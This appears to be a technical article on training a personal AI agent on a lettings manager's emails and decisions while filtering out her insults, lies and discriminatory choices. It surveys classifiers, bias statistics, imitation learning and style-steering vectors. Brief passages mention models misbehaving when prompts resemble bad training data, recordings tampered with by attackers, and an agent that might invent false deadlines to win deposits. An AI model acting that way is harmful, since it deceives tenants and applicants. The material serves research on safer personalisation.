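### How many flags are right

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the manager's 60 insulting emails and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,940. It produces 54 correct flags and 97 wrong ones, so 36% of its flags are right. In general, if π is the share of emails that are insulting, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct flags is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). Because insults are rare here, this proportion depends mostly on f. To make 90% of the flags right without catching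 fewer insults, the developer would have to cut f from 5% to about 0.3%.

The classifier could make many more mistakes because of how the manager writes. If it wrongly flagged her emails at the 31.2% rate that Veloso and colleagues found for one classifier on queer slang, it would produce about 600 wrong flags, and only one flag in 12 would be right.

A second review can correct many of these mistakes. Suppose someone reads the 151 flagged emails with their threads and confirms 95% of the real insults and 10% of the wrong flags. About 51 real insults and 10 harmless emails remain, so 84% of the confirmed flags are right. At two minutes an email, the review takes about five hours, compared with 67 hours to read all 2,000. A second language model could do it faster, but if it has the same bias against a dialect as the classifier, it will confirm the same mistakes.

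The review can't recover the six insults that the classifier missed, and it misses about three more. The developer can find some of the six by reading the manager's unflagged replies to angry tenants, since she tends to lose her temper with them. Of her 100 replies to angry tenants, 40 are insulting. If the classifier's error rates are the same for these replies, it flags 39 and leaves 61, of which four are insults. Reading those 61 takes another two hours and should turn up most of the four. A random sample of 61 from all 1,849 unflagged emails would probably contain none.

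### Why lies are harder to find

Deception rarely leaves such visible signs, since a false claim about rival offers reads just like a true one. In decades of psychology experiments, people have told lies from truths correctly only slightly more than half the time. Programs can do well on the kind of deceptive text they were trained on, such as fake hotel reviews, but often do much worse on other kinds.

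In Kang and colleagues' tests on insincere speech, the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, identified the speaker's real intention from four options 76.2% of the time. When the researchers gave Gemma-4-31B an excerpt of the expert's commentary, its accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 65.7% to 85.2%. The commentary partly gave away the answers, but it also supplied background that the dialogue left out. Scripted insincerity is also very different from a plain false statement in an email, which may contain no hint that anything is wrong.

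A *consistency check* looks for that missing background in other records. For each email, the system would:

1. extract statements that a file could confirm or contradict, such as the number of offers on a flat;
2. find the relevant calendar entries, applications, invoices or other messages;
3. work out what those files showed when the manager sent the email;
4. mark the statement as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

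The date matters because an offer that arrived on Friday doesn't make the manager's claim on Wednesday true. An empty folder doesn't prove that she lied, since someone may have made an offer by phone. Even a clear contradiction may only show that she was mistaken.

Suppose 400 of her emails, including all 40 false ones, contain a statement that the files should confirm or refute. The files contradict 30 of the 40 false statements and don't cover the other ten. They also wrongly contradict 18 of the 360 true statements because they are out of date. The check therefore produces 48 flags, of which 30, or 63%, are right. This is a better proportion than for the insults because 10% of the statements checked are false. But the system can't find the remaining ten lies, however good its model is. These numbers are invented, and the check could do far worse in a real office with patchy files.

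The developer can avoid part of the problem by searching for every statement about other offers, true or false, and keeping them all out of the examples. Finding emails on a subject is much easier than finding lies. Removing the true statements also matters because the agent will write about new flats and new applicants, so even a truthful old email can teach it to mention rival offers that don't exist, much as Pan's chatbot learned to promise escalations. The examples lose a few of the manager's true sentences, but the agent can still mention a real offer if it has checked the current file first.

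### Showing users what their agents would write

The manager knows better than any reviewer whether an offer existed or a contractor was in on a joke. But she may be a poor judge of her own conduct. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, tested whether people see their faults more readily when a machine displays them. They ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*

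In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings. Each listing showed a star rating and a host's name, which the researchers had chosen to sound distinctively African American or white. Participants then learned of research on how a host's race might affect such ratings. Finally, they looked at a set of ratings and judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced them. There were four versions of this last step:

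| What participants saw | Whose ratings they thought they were |
|---|---|
| Their own ratings | Their own |
| Their own ratings | An algorithm's |
| Their own ratings | Another person's |
| Ratings by an algorithm trained on their choices | An algorithm's |

Participants saw more bias in ratings when they believed that an algorithm or another person had produced them, even when the ratings were their own. Further experiments covered race, gender, age and attractiveness, and included ratings of drivers for ride services. Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that the effect persisted when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the judgments of someone else who had seen the same ratings. It did not extend to defensible influences such as star ratings, which participants acknowledged as readily in their own judgments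 as in an algorithm's.

Morewedge's explanation is that people judge themselves by what they remember thinking and others by their actions. Someone who doesn't remember thinking about race concludes that race played no part. People have no such memories for an algorithm, so they look at its results. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings, and they were more likely to do so when the researchers attributed the ratings to an algorithm. These corrections made the ratings less biased.

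This suggests showing the manager what an agent trained on her unfiltered record would write. The developer could have a trial agent answer 20 old complaints, show her the drafts as the agent's work and ask which she wouldn't send. She might object to a contemptuous draft even though she would defend the email it came from. The developer wouldn't need to deceive her, because the effect also appeared with real algorithms. But the experiments used numerical ratings, not emails. An insult is easier to see in an email than racial bias is in star ratings, so the manager may already know she insulted tenants and think they deserved it.

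The participants also knew which bias to look for, and people who don't know may miss it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of biased hiring recommendations, participants who didn't notice the bias edited the scores as if the system were merely making errors. People with more favorable attitudes toward the applicants they were judging seemed more likely to notice the bias and correct it, so the users whose drafts most need checking may be the worst at checking them. *Social bias blind spots* (Jaeger, Paolacci and Boegershausen, 2025) found that people seem to tolerate outcomes biased by attractiveness partly because they don't spontaneously notice them. A useful review would therefore show several drafts side by side and ask a specific question, such as "Do any of these insult the tenant?"

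Frequent exposure to an agent's faults may even be harmful. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that participants became more biased after working with a biased algorithm. The change was as large as the improvement in participants who worked with an accurate algorithm, but those who worked with the biased one reported being influenced less. This is a reason to review the unfiltered drafts once and then delete them, instead of putting them in the manager's inbox every morning.

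### Deleting, rewriting or labeling

After finding an offending email, the developer can delete it, rewrite it while preserving its legitimate meaning, or keep it with a label. Cheruvu and colleagues compared versions of these treatments when they fine-tuned chatbots on conversations that included toxic replies. In one set of tests, they trained LLaMA-2-Chat on a mixture in which 30% of the replies were offensive, then measured how often it answered abusive messages with toxic replies.

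| Treatment of flagged replies | LLaMA-2-Chat judge | OpenAI service | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Delete them | 28.2% | 38.0% | 29.0% |
| Replace them with one stock reply | 0.9% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Replace them with a reply that fits the conversation | 7.1% | 27.5% | 14.9% |

The columns show which tool flagged the replies. A model trained with no toxic replies scored 8.8%. After training on toxic replies, the chatbots still almost never gave toxic replies to harmless messages, so a test with only harmless messages would have missed the problem.

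**Deletion** reduced toxic replies the least, probably because almost the only remaining examples of how to answer abuse were toxic replies the classifier had missed. The manager's record suits deletion better because she is often civil to angry tenants. If the developer deleted everything the classifier flagged, 61 of her 100 replies to angry tenants would remain, and the share containing insults would fall from 40% to about 7%.

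The main drawback of deletion is that it removes legitimate material along with the insults. Without a second review, the developer would delete 97 harmless emails, probably most of them blunt. If 70 of the 97 were blunt, the agent would lose 35% of its examples of her blunt style. Deleting a whole email also removes useful details, such as when the plumber is coming.

**Rewriting** can keep those details. "Are you an idiot? The plumber comes Tuesday. Be in." becomes "The plumber comes Tuesday. Be in." This removes the insult but keeps the bluntness and the information. The agent also keeps an example of a civil answer to an angry message, which is probably why replacement worked much better than deletion in Cheruvu and colleagues' tests.

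Their replacements were not rewrites in this sense, though. A model wrote the fitting replies from the earlier conversation without seeing the toxic reply, and aimed for empathy, not the original speaker's style. The stock reply, a vague apology, produced the lowest toxicity, but a manager's agent that learned to answer every angry tenant that way would be useless. The tests therefore support replacing a toxic answer with a civil one, but don't measure how much of a user's style survives. LLaMA-2 is also an old model. The classifier that graded the results missed about 40% of offensive replies, so the true rates were probably higher.

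A rewriting model may also add its own style of politeness. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models overuse politeness that minimizes imposition, even where people prefer to build rapport. In the manager's email, "Be in" could become "I would be grateful if you could arrange to be available", which no longer sounds like her. A rewriter could also standardize a user's dialect, the subject of *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). The safest instruction is to remove the offending words and change nothing else. The developer can then compare the rewrite with the original and reject it if it adds a greeting, an apology or a new fact.

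Lies are harder to rewrite because the false statement is often the point of the message. If the first half of "Someone else has offered the full rent, so send the deposit by five" is cut, the applicant may still infer a false deadline. "I'd like to settle this today. Can you send the deposit by five?" keeps the manager's goal without the deception. If a message has no honest purpose, it is better to delete it.

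**Labeling** preserves everything and lets the developer undo a mistaken flag. It works best when the software, not the model, enforces the label. A retrieval system can exclude an insulting email from its style examples but still search it for facts, such as the time of a plumber's appointment. If the system instead puts the email in the prompt with the note "do not copy the insult", the model has to ignore part of an example, and Xiong and colleagues found that agents closely follow examples that resemble their current task. Models fine-tuned by Dubiński and colleagues misbehaved when a prompt resembled their bad training data, so an agent fine-tuned on labeled messages might learn to be insulting whenever something like the label appears.

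Developers can also use the labels to train a model to avoid flagged replies. Cheruvu and colleagues paired each flagged reply with its replacement and used direct preference optimization to make the replacement more probable and the flagged reply less probable. With OpenAI's service and fitting replacements, this extra step cut toxic replies from 27.5% to 15.4%. It worked much less well when the model had not first trained on the replacements. On a second set of conversations, in which the toxic replies agreed with abuse, expressed prejudice or ignored distress, the model gave toxic replies 30.9% of the time without that earlier training and 3.2% with it.

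Labels also help with messages that nobody has judged yet, such as the manager's white lies to her aunt or a statement that her files neither support nor contradict. The developer can keep these out of the agent's examples until the manager answers a question about them, and put them back if her answer clears them.

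## Learning from past decisions and demonstrations

A lettings manager has made 500 decisions on applicants, approving 60% of those from group A and 40% of those from group B. A developer can't remove any bias from this record by deleting bad decisions, because the bias would be in the gap between the two rates. Before trying to remove the gap, the developer has to find out whether it reflects discrimination.

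### Reading the approval gap

Group B's approval rate is 0.67 times group A's. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the ratio doesn't depend on how many decisions were made. The developer can use a significance test to work out how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the user treated both groups alike. The user approved 260 of 500 applicants, or 52%. If 52% were the true rate for both groups, the gap between their observed rates would have a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 × (1/300 + 1/200)), or about 4.6 percentage points. The actual gap of 20 points is 4.4 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about one in 86,000 such records.

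Many users have far fewer decisions on file. If she had approved 18 of 30 applicants in group A and 8 of 20 in group B, the approval rates would still be 60% and 40%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The test can therefore miss serious discrimination when the record is small.

The test also can't tell discrimination from a legitimate difference between the applicants. Both of the following breakdowns add up to the manager's totals:

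| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| **If references explain the gap** | | |
| Good references | 144 of 180 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Weak references | 36 of 120 (30%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
| **If references don't explain it** | | |
| Good references | 120 of 150 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Weak references | 60 of 150 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

In the upper half, she treats applicants with similar references alike, and group A has more good references. In the lower half, group B applicants do 20 points worse than group A applicants, whatever their references. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) defines disparity as a difference between the decisions on people who differ only in their group, which is what the lower half shows.

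This comparison depends on reliable information about the applicants. If "weak references" is the manager's own note, her bias may have shaped it, and comparing applicants who have the same note would hide that bias. Payslips and rent records are safer. The developer should also check whether good references predict how a tenancy will go, because a pointless requirement that disadvantages one group more than others can be a legal problem in itself.

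### Deleting the group label

Suppose the gap is pure discrimination, so that approval depends only on group. Deleting the group column before training would still leave clues to each applicant's group, because the files show where applicants live now, and 80% of group A live in the north of the city, compared with 20% of group B.

| District | Group A | Group B | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
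| North | 240 | 40 | 144 + 16 = 160 | 57.1% |
| South | 60 | 160 | 36 + 64 = 100 | 45.5% |

A model that learns approval rates by district scores northerners at 57.1% and southerners at 45.5%. The average score is 54.8% for group A and 47.8% for group B, a gap of about 7 points instead of 20. The fraction of the gap that remains is the squared correlation between group and district, here 0.35. If 95% of group A and 5% of group B lived in the north, 16 points would remain. Real files also contain names, schools and the applicants' own writing, and a capable model can combine these to guess the group fairly well.

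A 7-point gap in scores can also become a much larger gap in decisions. If the agent approves everyone who scores above 50%, it accepts every northerner and rejects every southerner. It therefore accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 points, three times the manager's own.

Keeping the group column during training can work better. A model trained on both columns uses group to predict approvals and gives district no weight. The developer can then score each applicant twice, once as a member of each group, and average the two scores with the same weights for everyone. In this example, every applicant gets 52%, so the gap disappears. The method requires group data that the developer can legally hold and use. It also removes only the bias that the group column captures. If the manager is also biased against people from the south, whatever their group, the model will still penalize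 them for their district.

Hiding the group can backfire when the user makes the final decision. Gillis and colleagues asked people to estimate strangers' math test scores. Participants saw each stranger's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants gave men higher estimates on average, although women had done better. When men and women had separate averages, the difference in estimates was indistinguishable from zero. These results are preliminary, and participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to scores rather than given women lower estimates than men with the same profile. Still, if the manager wrongly believes that group B tenants pay late, a ranking that hides the group gives her no reason to change her mind.

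### Predicting how tenancies turn out

The model could predict what the owners care about, such as whether a tenant pays on time, instead of what the manager would decide. Her files show who paid on time among the applicants she approved. A model trained this way may even favor the group she disfavors, which Rambachan and Roth (2020) call *bias reversal* in *Bias In, Bias Out?*.

Their main example is police searches. An officer searches pedestrians who seem likely enough to be carrying contraband, and judges this partly from behavior that nobody records. The people searched are therefore more suspicious than others with similar recorded details, so a model trained on the results overestimates how often people with those details carry contraband. If the officer is biased and searches African Americans on weaker suspicion, more of those searches find nothing, and the model predicts a lower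 risk for African Americans. If the police then searched only people the model rated as risky, they would search fewer African Americans than if the model had been trained on an unbiased officer's searches.

In hiring, bias leads to fewer records of the disfavored group instead of more, but the result is similar. A manager who is biased against black applicants hires only those who strike her as exceptionally good, partly for reasons that aren't in their files. They do well, so the model predicts that black applicants with similar files will do well too. Suppose she hires other applicants when their expected performance is at least c, but black applicants only when it is at least c + τ, where τ measures her bias. As τ rises, the black employees in the data become more impressive in unrecorded ways, and the model's predictions for black applicants rise with them.

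The argument needs all of the following conditions:

- The outcome is visible only for people the decision-maker selected.
- She sets a different bar for one group, as if choosing its members cost her something.
- She can see something informative that the data leave out.

A lettings example with new numbers shows how much depends on what the model predicts. Each group has 100 applicants, all with identical files. In each group, 50 applicants make a good impression at the viewing, and 90% of them would pay on time. The other 50 make a poor impression, and 60% of them would pay on time. The manager approves everyone in group A but only the 50 who impress her in group B.

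| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B | Effect on her bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she approves the applicant | 100% | 50% | Copied |
| Whether an approved tenant pays on time | 75% | 90% | Reversed |
| Whether the applicant is approved and pays on time | 75% | 45% | Copied |

In each group, 75% would actually pay on time. The mistake in the last row is easy to make because the result looks like a prediction about payment. A developer who fills in rejected applicants' missing outcomes as "did not pay" puts the manager's decisions back into the data.

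Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk program. They treated the officers' stated reasons as the unrecorded information and removed some searches to simulate different amounts of bias. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model trained to predict contraband placed fewer of them in the riskier half. A model trained to predict the search itself, or a search that found contraband, placed more of them there.

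A developer shouldn't rely on reversal to make an agent fair. The model in the example overrates group B, which is unfair to group A applicants and gives the owners inaccurate predictions. The argument also assumes that the outcomes are recorded without bias. If the manager logs a late payment after one day for tenants in group B and after a week for tenants in group A, the recorded outcomes are biased too. She also approved only 80 applicants from group B, which is little data for any prediction. Predicting outcomes is still the better starting point for choosing tenants, because a model that predicts her approvals will copy her bias even if it works perfectly.

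### Rushed decisions and decisions made for the agent

Some tasks have no outcome to predict. For example, nobody records whether a manager was right to answer one applicant before another, so the agent has to learn from the manager's choices, and the developer has to decide which of those choices to use.

Decisions made in a hurry are probably worse examples for an agent to learn from. The Facebook audit in *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) found more bias in newsfeeds than in friend suggestions, but it couldn't isolate the effect of haste because the two systems differ in other ways. The researchers therefore also ran experiments. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations, each with a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five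 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same set of people.

| | Unrushed | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' preference for recommenders from their own group | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Model's preference for the same recommenders | about 1 place higher | 2.7 places higher |

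In a second experiment, 753 white men showed only a small preference for recommenders from their own group, which was not statistically significant and was no larger among those who were rushed. Yet models trained on their choices moved those recommenders up by 1.9 places when the men were not rushed and 3.3 places when they were. A model averages away the many unrecorded reasons for a choice, so a slight but regular preference accounts for more of the variation that remains. Ranking then turns small differences in score into whole places on a list. A developer could therefore find no significant gap in a user's decisions and still produce a biased agent.

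The evidence that haste makes people more biased is weaker, since only one of the two experiments showed this effect in the participants' own choices. In a registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned larger experiments with 3,200 white men. Some would have only one minute, because the researchers didn't know how much time pressure it takes to make choices automatic.

People also choose differently when they know an AI is learning from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had participants play a bargaining game in which a partner proposes how to split $10. If the participant rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Participants who knew that their answers would train an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did, but responded no differently to offers of $4 to $6. In *The consequences of AI training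 on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found across five studies that people did this whether or not they could benefit from the training. They kept doing it in a later session, after the researchers had told them that their answers would no longer train anything.

Turning down a bad offer to oneself is different from treating an applicant fairly, so this result is less encouraging than it sounds. The participants' motive is also uncertain. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggested that they may just have followed a natural urge to reject unfair offers. The follow-up by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, also points toward intuition rather than calculation. Other people may have worse aims. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post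 racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

For the manager's agent, these findings suggest collecting some new decisions instead of relying on the old ones. The developer could give her 100 old applications with the names and addresses removed, and ask her to decide each again and write down why. Telling her the agent is learning probably wouldn't make her think carefully, but having to give reasons might. The new decisions may be fairer than her usual ones, which makes them better examples but worse evidence of how she normally behaves, so the developer should keep the old record to measure the gap.

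Picking out the old decisions that took the user longest would be less work, but the agent would then learn mostly from hard cases, because many of the quick decisions were easy ones.

The new decisions can also correct the old ones. Agan and colleagues propose training a model to predict how people's considered preferences differ from their habitual choices, and adding the predicted difference to the original score. If the manager used to approve 40% of a certain kind of applicant but approves 55% on reflection, the agent adds 15 points to those applicants' scores. A small sample of considered decisions may be enough, because the correction only has to capture the differences.

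An agent that retrieves past decisions instead of training on them needs similar care. *DemoShapley* (2024) tested models that predicted people's incomes from 16 or 32 examples in the prompt. The more the examples linked income to gender, the more biased the predictions generally became, even though the test cases contained no such link. If the manager's agent looks up 16 similar applications, the developer can at least make sure that the approvals among them aren't nearly all from group A.

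### Demonstrations with good and bad steps

With demonstrations, the simplest kind of imitation uses the same rule as fine-tuning on emails, with actions in place of replies. The developer trains the agent to minimize

−Σ log π(a | s),

where s is the situation at each step, a is what the manager did next, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would do the same.

To avoid copying her shortcuts too, developers usually give each step a weight w and minimize −Σ w log π(a | s) instead. A weight of 1 keeps the step as an example, 0 removes it, and a weight in between makes it count for less. According to *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026), most methods for mixed-quality demonstrations either weight examples like this or filter them out.

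Many methods apply one weight to a whole recording, which *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) criticizes as coarse. A bad recording can consist mostly of good steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a manual check of 20 recordings of software agents failing at their tasks, in which no more than 24% of the steps were mistakes. Its method uses a language model to mark which steps are worth learning from. In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) describe a similar program for robots, which discards only the faulty parts of a person's demonstration. The robots they trained on the remaining parts performed better.

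Filtering out bad steps works less well when the fault is something the user didn't do. If the developer deletes the manager's tick for references she never opened, the agent learns to leave the box empty but not to open the references. The developer has to add that step or find a recording in which she checked the references properly.

Keeping only the successful recordings wouldn't help either, because a recording with the false tick still ends in a completed form and counts as successful. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with recordings that an attacker has tampered with. It also warns that an agent trained to forget information may still act on it without ever stating it. So asking the agent whether it checks references is no substitute for watching it fill in the form.

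### Learning from examples of what to avoid

A weight of zero makes the agent ignore a bad step without discouraging it. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, developed a method called ContraDICE that also steers the agent away from bad demonstrations. It minimizes

D(agent, good) − α D(agent, bad),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two patterns of behavior differ. Here a pattern means how often someone ends up in each situation and takes each action there. The agent gets a better score for being close to the good demonstrations and far from the bad ones, and α sets how much the bad ones matter. Keeping α below 1 makes the problem *convex*, which means that training can't get stuck at a solution that only looks best from nearby.

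The method needs a few demonstrations labeled good, a few labeled bad, and a larger unlabeled collection. It first trains two classifiers to estimate how much more common each step is in the good set, and in the bad set, than in the collection as a whole. From these it gives each step the score

log(good ÷ all) − α log(bad ÷ all).

Suppose that ticking the box without opening the references makes up 1% of the relevant steps in the good recordings, 50% in the bad ones and 10% overall. With α = 0.5, its score is log 0.1 − 0.5 log 5, or about −3.1. A step that is equally common in the good and bad recordings and overall scores 0. The method then estimates the value of each step, including what it leads to later, and imitates the recordings with more weight on steps with higher values.

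Hoang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that ran, handled tools or worked in a kitchen, using 18 combinations of task and data. In the running tasks, the method had one good demonstration and ten bad ones. A score of 0 means random behavior, and about 100 means expert performance.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitate only the good demonstrations | 2.9 |
| Imitate the whole unlabeled collection | 26.4 |
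| Best earlier method tested, without bad demonstrations | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without bad demonstrations | 78.8 |
| Older weighting method, adapted to use bad demonstrations | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE with bad demonstrations | 94.1 |

The bad demonstrations raised ContraDICE's score by about 15 points, but the adapted older method failed almost completely with them, so how a method uses bad examples matters a great deal. The bad examples mostly showed clumsiness, such as a robot falling over and failing at its task. A manager who skips the references finishes her task sooner, so these results don't show how well ContraDICE would suppress misconduct that gets the task done.

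Hoang and colleagues also assume that the labels are correct, and someone has to supply those labels for misconduct. Even with correct labels, the agent can learn the wrong lesson. If the manager is brisk in most of the bad recordings and unhurried in the good ones, brisk steps get low scores too, and the agent learns to avoid a harmless part of her style. The good set should therefore include recordings in which she is brisk and honest.

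A written comment can separate the two more clearly than a number. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) label each step with a short text that describes the progress so far, whether the action was good and how to correct it. They train a language model to produce such comments, then train the agent to choose actions likely to earn the comments an expert's action would. Their agents consistently outperformed earlier methods on eight simulated control tasks. For the manager's form, the comment might be "Box ticked too early; open the references first", which identifies the missing step without mentioning her speed. But Yang and colleagues generated their labels with rules based on measurements such as the distance to an object, and nobody has an equally simple rule for recognizing an unfair refusal. The method also needs a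 small set of expert demonstrations.

### Learning the user's goal

An agent could work out what the manager is trying to achieve and pursue it in its own way rather than copy what she does, as in Russell's example of the bribed passport official. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In a simple version, the developer lists features that might matter to the manager, such as an applicant's income, rent history and move-in date. The program calculates a value for each option as a weighted sum of its features. It then adjusts the weights to make her actual choices as probable as possible, on the assumption that she usually picks options with higher values.

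Inferring goals from past decisions could separate the manager's false deadlines from her wish to let flats by the end of the month. But the same choices often fit several goals. She may want to avoid an empty flat or to finish her paperwork before a holiday, and an agent that guesses wrong could fill the flat with the first person who calls.

The goal can also be discriminatory. If the manager's dislike of group B takes 4 points off every applicant from it, a program that fits her choices well will include that penalty in its estimate of her goal, and correctly, because the penalty is part of what she wants. Agan and colleagues' model of choice helps show why data from more careful decisions won't solve this. In their model, a person's inclination to choose something depends on u(1 − bg), where u is how much they want it, g is 1 if it comes from another group and 0 otherwise, and b is a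 bias that grows when they are rushed. Slower decisions reduce b, but they don't remove a dislike of group B that she holds even on reflection, because that dislike is already in u.

An explicit goal has one advantage over imitation in that the developer can read the weights, see a penalty of 4 points for group B, and set it to zero. But if the list of features leaves out the group, the penalty moves to the district or another substitute, as it did when the developer deleted the group column. A goal that sounds reasonable can also conceal the penalty. For example, "tenants who will fit in with the neighbors" favors group A in a building where nearly everyone belongs to it. For a task like choosing tenants, it is probably safer to have the manager and the owners write down the goal, for example as rent paid on time and a flat kept in good condition, and to use the manager's past choices only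 to decide how much each part matters.

The agent also needs limits on how it pursues the goal. An agent whose only goal is to let flats by the end of the month might find that false deadlines bring in deposits, even if the developer had removed every false deadline from the record.

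## Learning a user's style without the misconduct

Suppose the lettings manager answers a complaint with "Are you an idiot? The plumber comes Tuesday. Be in." Her agent should learn the short sentences and the lack of a greeting, but not the insult. A developer can delete or rewrite such emails before the agent learns from them, but the classifier used to find them will miss some. If a user is contemptuous in most of what she writes, deletion would also leave very little of her style to learn. Several newer methods keep more of the user's writing and try to control which traits the model picks up from it.

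### Style as a direction

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, developed StyleVector, which represents a person's style as an activation vector and needs no training. It works as follows:

1. Take an item from the record, made up of a request x and the user's text y. Ask a general model to respond to x without showing it anything the user wrote. Its answer, ŷ, is the neutral text.
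2. Run the model over x followed by y, then over x followed by ŷ. Each time, note the activations h at the last token (a word or piece of a word) in one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the neutral activations from the user's, and average the differences over all n items:

   s = (1/n) Σ [h(x, y) − h(x, ŷ)]

4. Whenever the model writes a new token for the user, replace its activations h with h + αs.

Both texts respond to the same request, so the subtraction should cancel most of the content and leave the style. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the request determined much of the content, as when the model had to write a headline for an article. But a manager's email reply can include facts that aren't in the tenant's complaint, such as that the plumber is coming on Tuesday. An answer written from the complaint alone would differ from the manager's in facts as well as style, and some of the factual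 difference would end up in the vector. For email, the neutral text should therefore probably be a plain paraphrase of the manager's reply.

The researchers used Llama 2 as the writer and GPT-3.5 for the neutral texts. One of their measures was ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many words the output shares, in the same order, with what the person wrote. StyleVector raised this score from 0.109 to 0.137 for academic paper titles and from 0.251 to 0.283 for tweets, but made almost no difference for paper abstracts. It scored higher than retrieval and fine-tuned adapters on all six tasks, and each user's vector took up about 1/1,700 as much space as an adapter. StyleVector worked best in the middle and later layers, and too large an α disrupted the writing.

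A person writes differently in different situations, though, and a single average blurs those differences. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GLASS, which uses one vector for the user's general habits and another for the situation.

GLASS computes the general, or global, vector using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that converts the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number in the list tends to represent something recognizable, whereas a number in the original activations may respond to many unrelated things. GLASS averages these lists over every token the user wrote and converts the average back into an ordinary activation vector.

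To build the local vectors, GLASS sorts the user's past requests into groups that use similar words. Within each group, it compares the activations for the user's own text, which the model reads after other examples by that user, with the activations for text that the model writes after examples by other people. When a new request arrives, GLASS finds the closest group and adds that group's vector and the global vector at different layers.

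Chen and colleagues compared the two methods using Llama 3 and the writing of 200 users. In the table, the first number is the ROUGE-L score and the second is GPT-5's rating, from 1 to 5, of how closely the text resembled the user's writing.

| Task | No personalization | StyleVector | GLASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.131; 1.12 | 0.152; 1.95 | 0.164; 2.09 |
| Paper titles | 0.388; 1.13 | 0.394; 2.02 | 0.430; 2.16 |
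| Product reviews | 0.073; 1.10 | 0.121; 1.98 | 0.129; 2.13 |
| Reddit posts | 0.073; 1.08 | 0.088; 1.85 | 0.095; 1.99 |

GLASS ranked first among nine methods on 11 of 12 measures, but its imitations were still far from convincing, with a rating of about 2 out of 5.

These tests measure resemblance, not harm to recipients. GPT-5 rated style, the user's apparent preferences, choice of content, distinctiveness of the text and overall likeness. If the manager's real reply contained an insult, an agent that repeated the insult word for word would get a higher ROUGE-L score than one that left it out. GPT-5 would probably also rate the insulting version as more distinctive.

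### When rudeness counts as style

Neither group of researchers studied rude users, but we can infer from StyleVector's formula how it would treat one. A language model asked for a neutral reply will usually write a courteous one, such as "Thank you for letting us know. The plumber will visit on Tuesday. Could you please be at home?" Subtracting this from the manager's email leaves her brevity, her bluntness and her insult, and the method would treat all three as style.

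Even her civil emails could cause trouble. Subtracting a text full of thanks and apologies from them gives a vector that points away from both, so a large α could make the agent ruder than the manager. Using a plain neutral text without these courtesies would reduce this risk.

The amount of insult in the vector also depends on which emails are averaged. Suppose an insulting email shifts the activations by 5 units in one direction. Across all 2,000 emails, 3% are insulting, so the average contains 0.15 units of insult. Among the 100 replies to angry tenants, 40% are insulting, so the average contains 2 units. If GLASS grouped these replies separately, their local vector could contain about 13 times as much insult as a vector for the whole record, and the system would use it when writing to the people she is most likely to insult.

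One remedy is to keep the insult in the neutral text, such as "You are an idiot. The plumber will come on Tuesday, so you need to be at home." The insult is then on both sides of the subtraction and mostly cancels, while her clipped style remains. The model that writes the neutral text must not refuse to include the insult or soften it, because any harshness it leaves out would remain in the vector.

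The developer could also edit the manager's side of the comparison. In an example of such an edit, Zhang and colleagues had GPT rewrite one user's old headlines to end in exclamation marks. After they recalculated the vector, the model's new headline ended in an exclamation mark too.

**Removing an insult direction.** If neither text can be changed reliably, the developer can measure the insult direction separately, using pairs of texts that differ only in the insult. The average difference in activations between the insulting and clean versions, scaled to length 1, is û. *ConVAWG* (2026) similarly derived a toxicity direction from toxic and clean online comments, but used it to make models more toxic, for synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) steered text from polite to impolite and vice versa, which suggests that developers can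 adjust politeness inside a model too.

To remove the insult, the developer subtracts the part of the style vector that lies along û:

s′ = s − (s·û)û.

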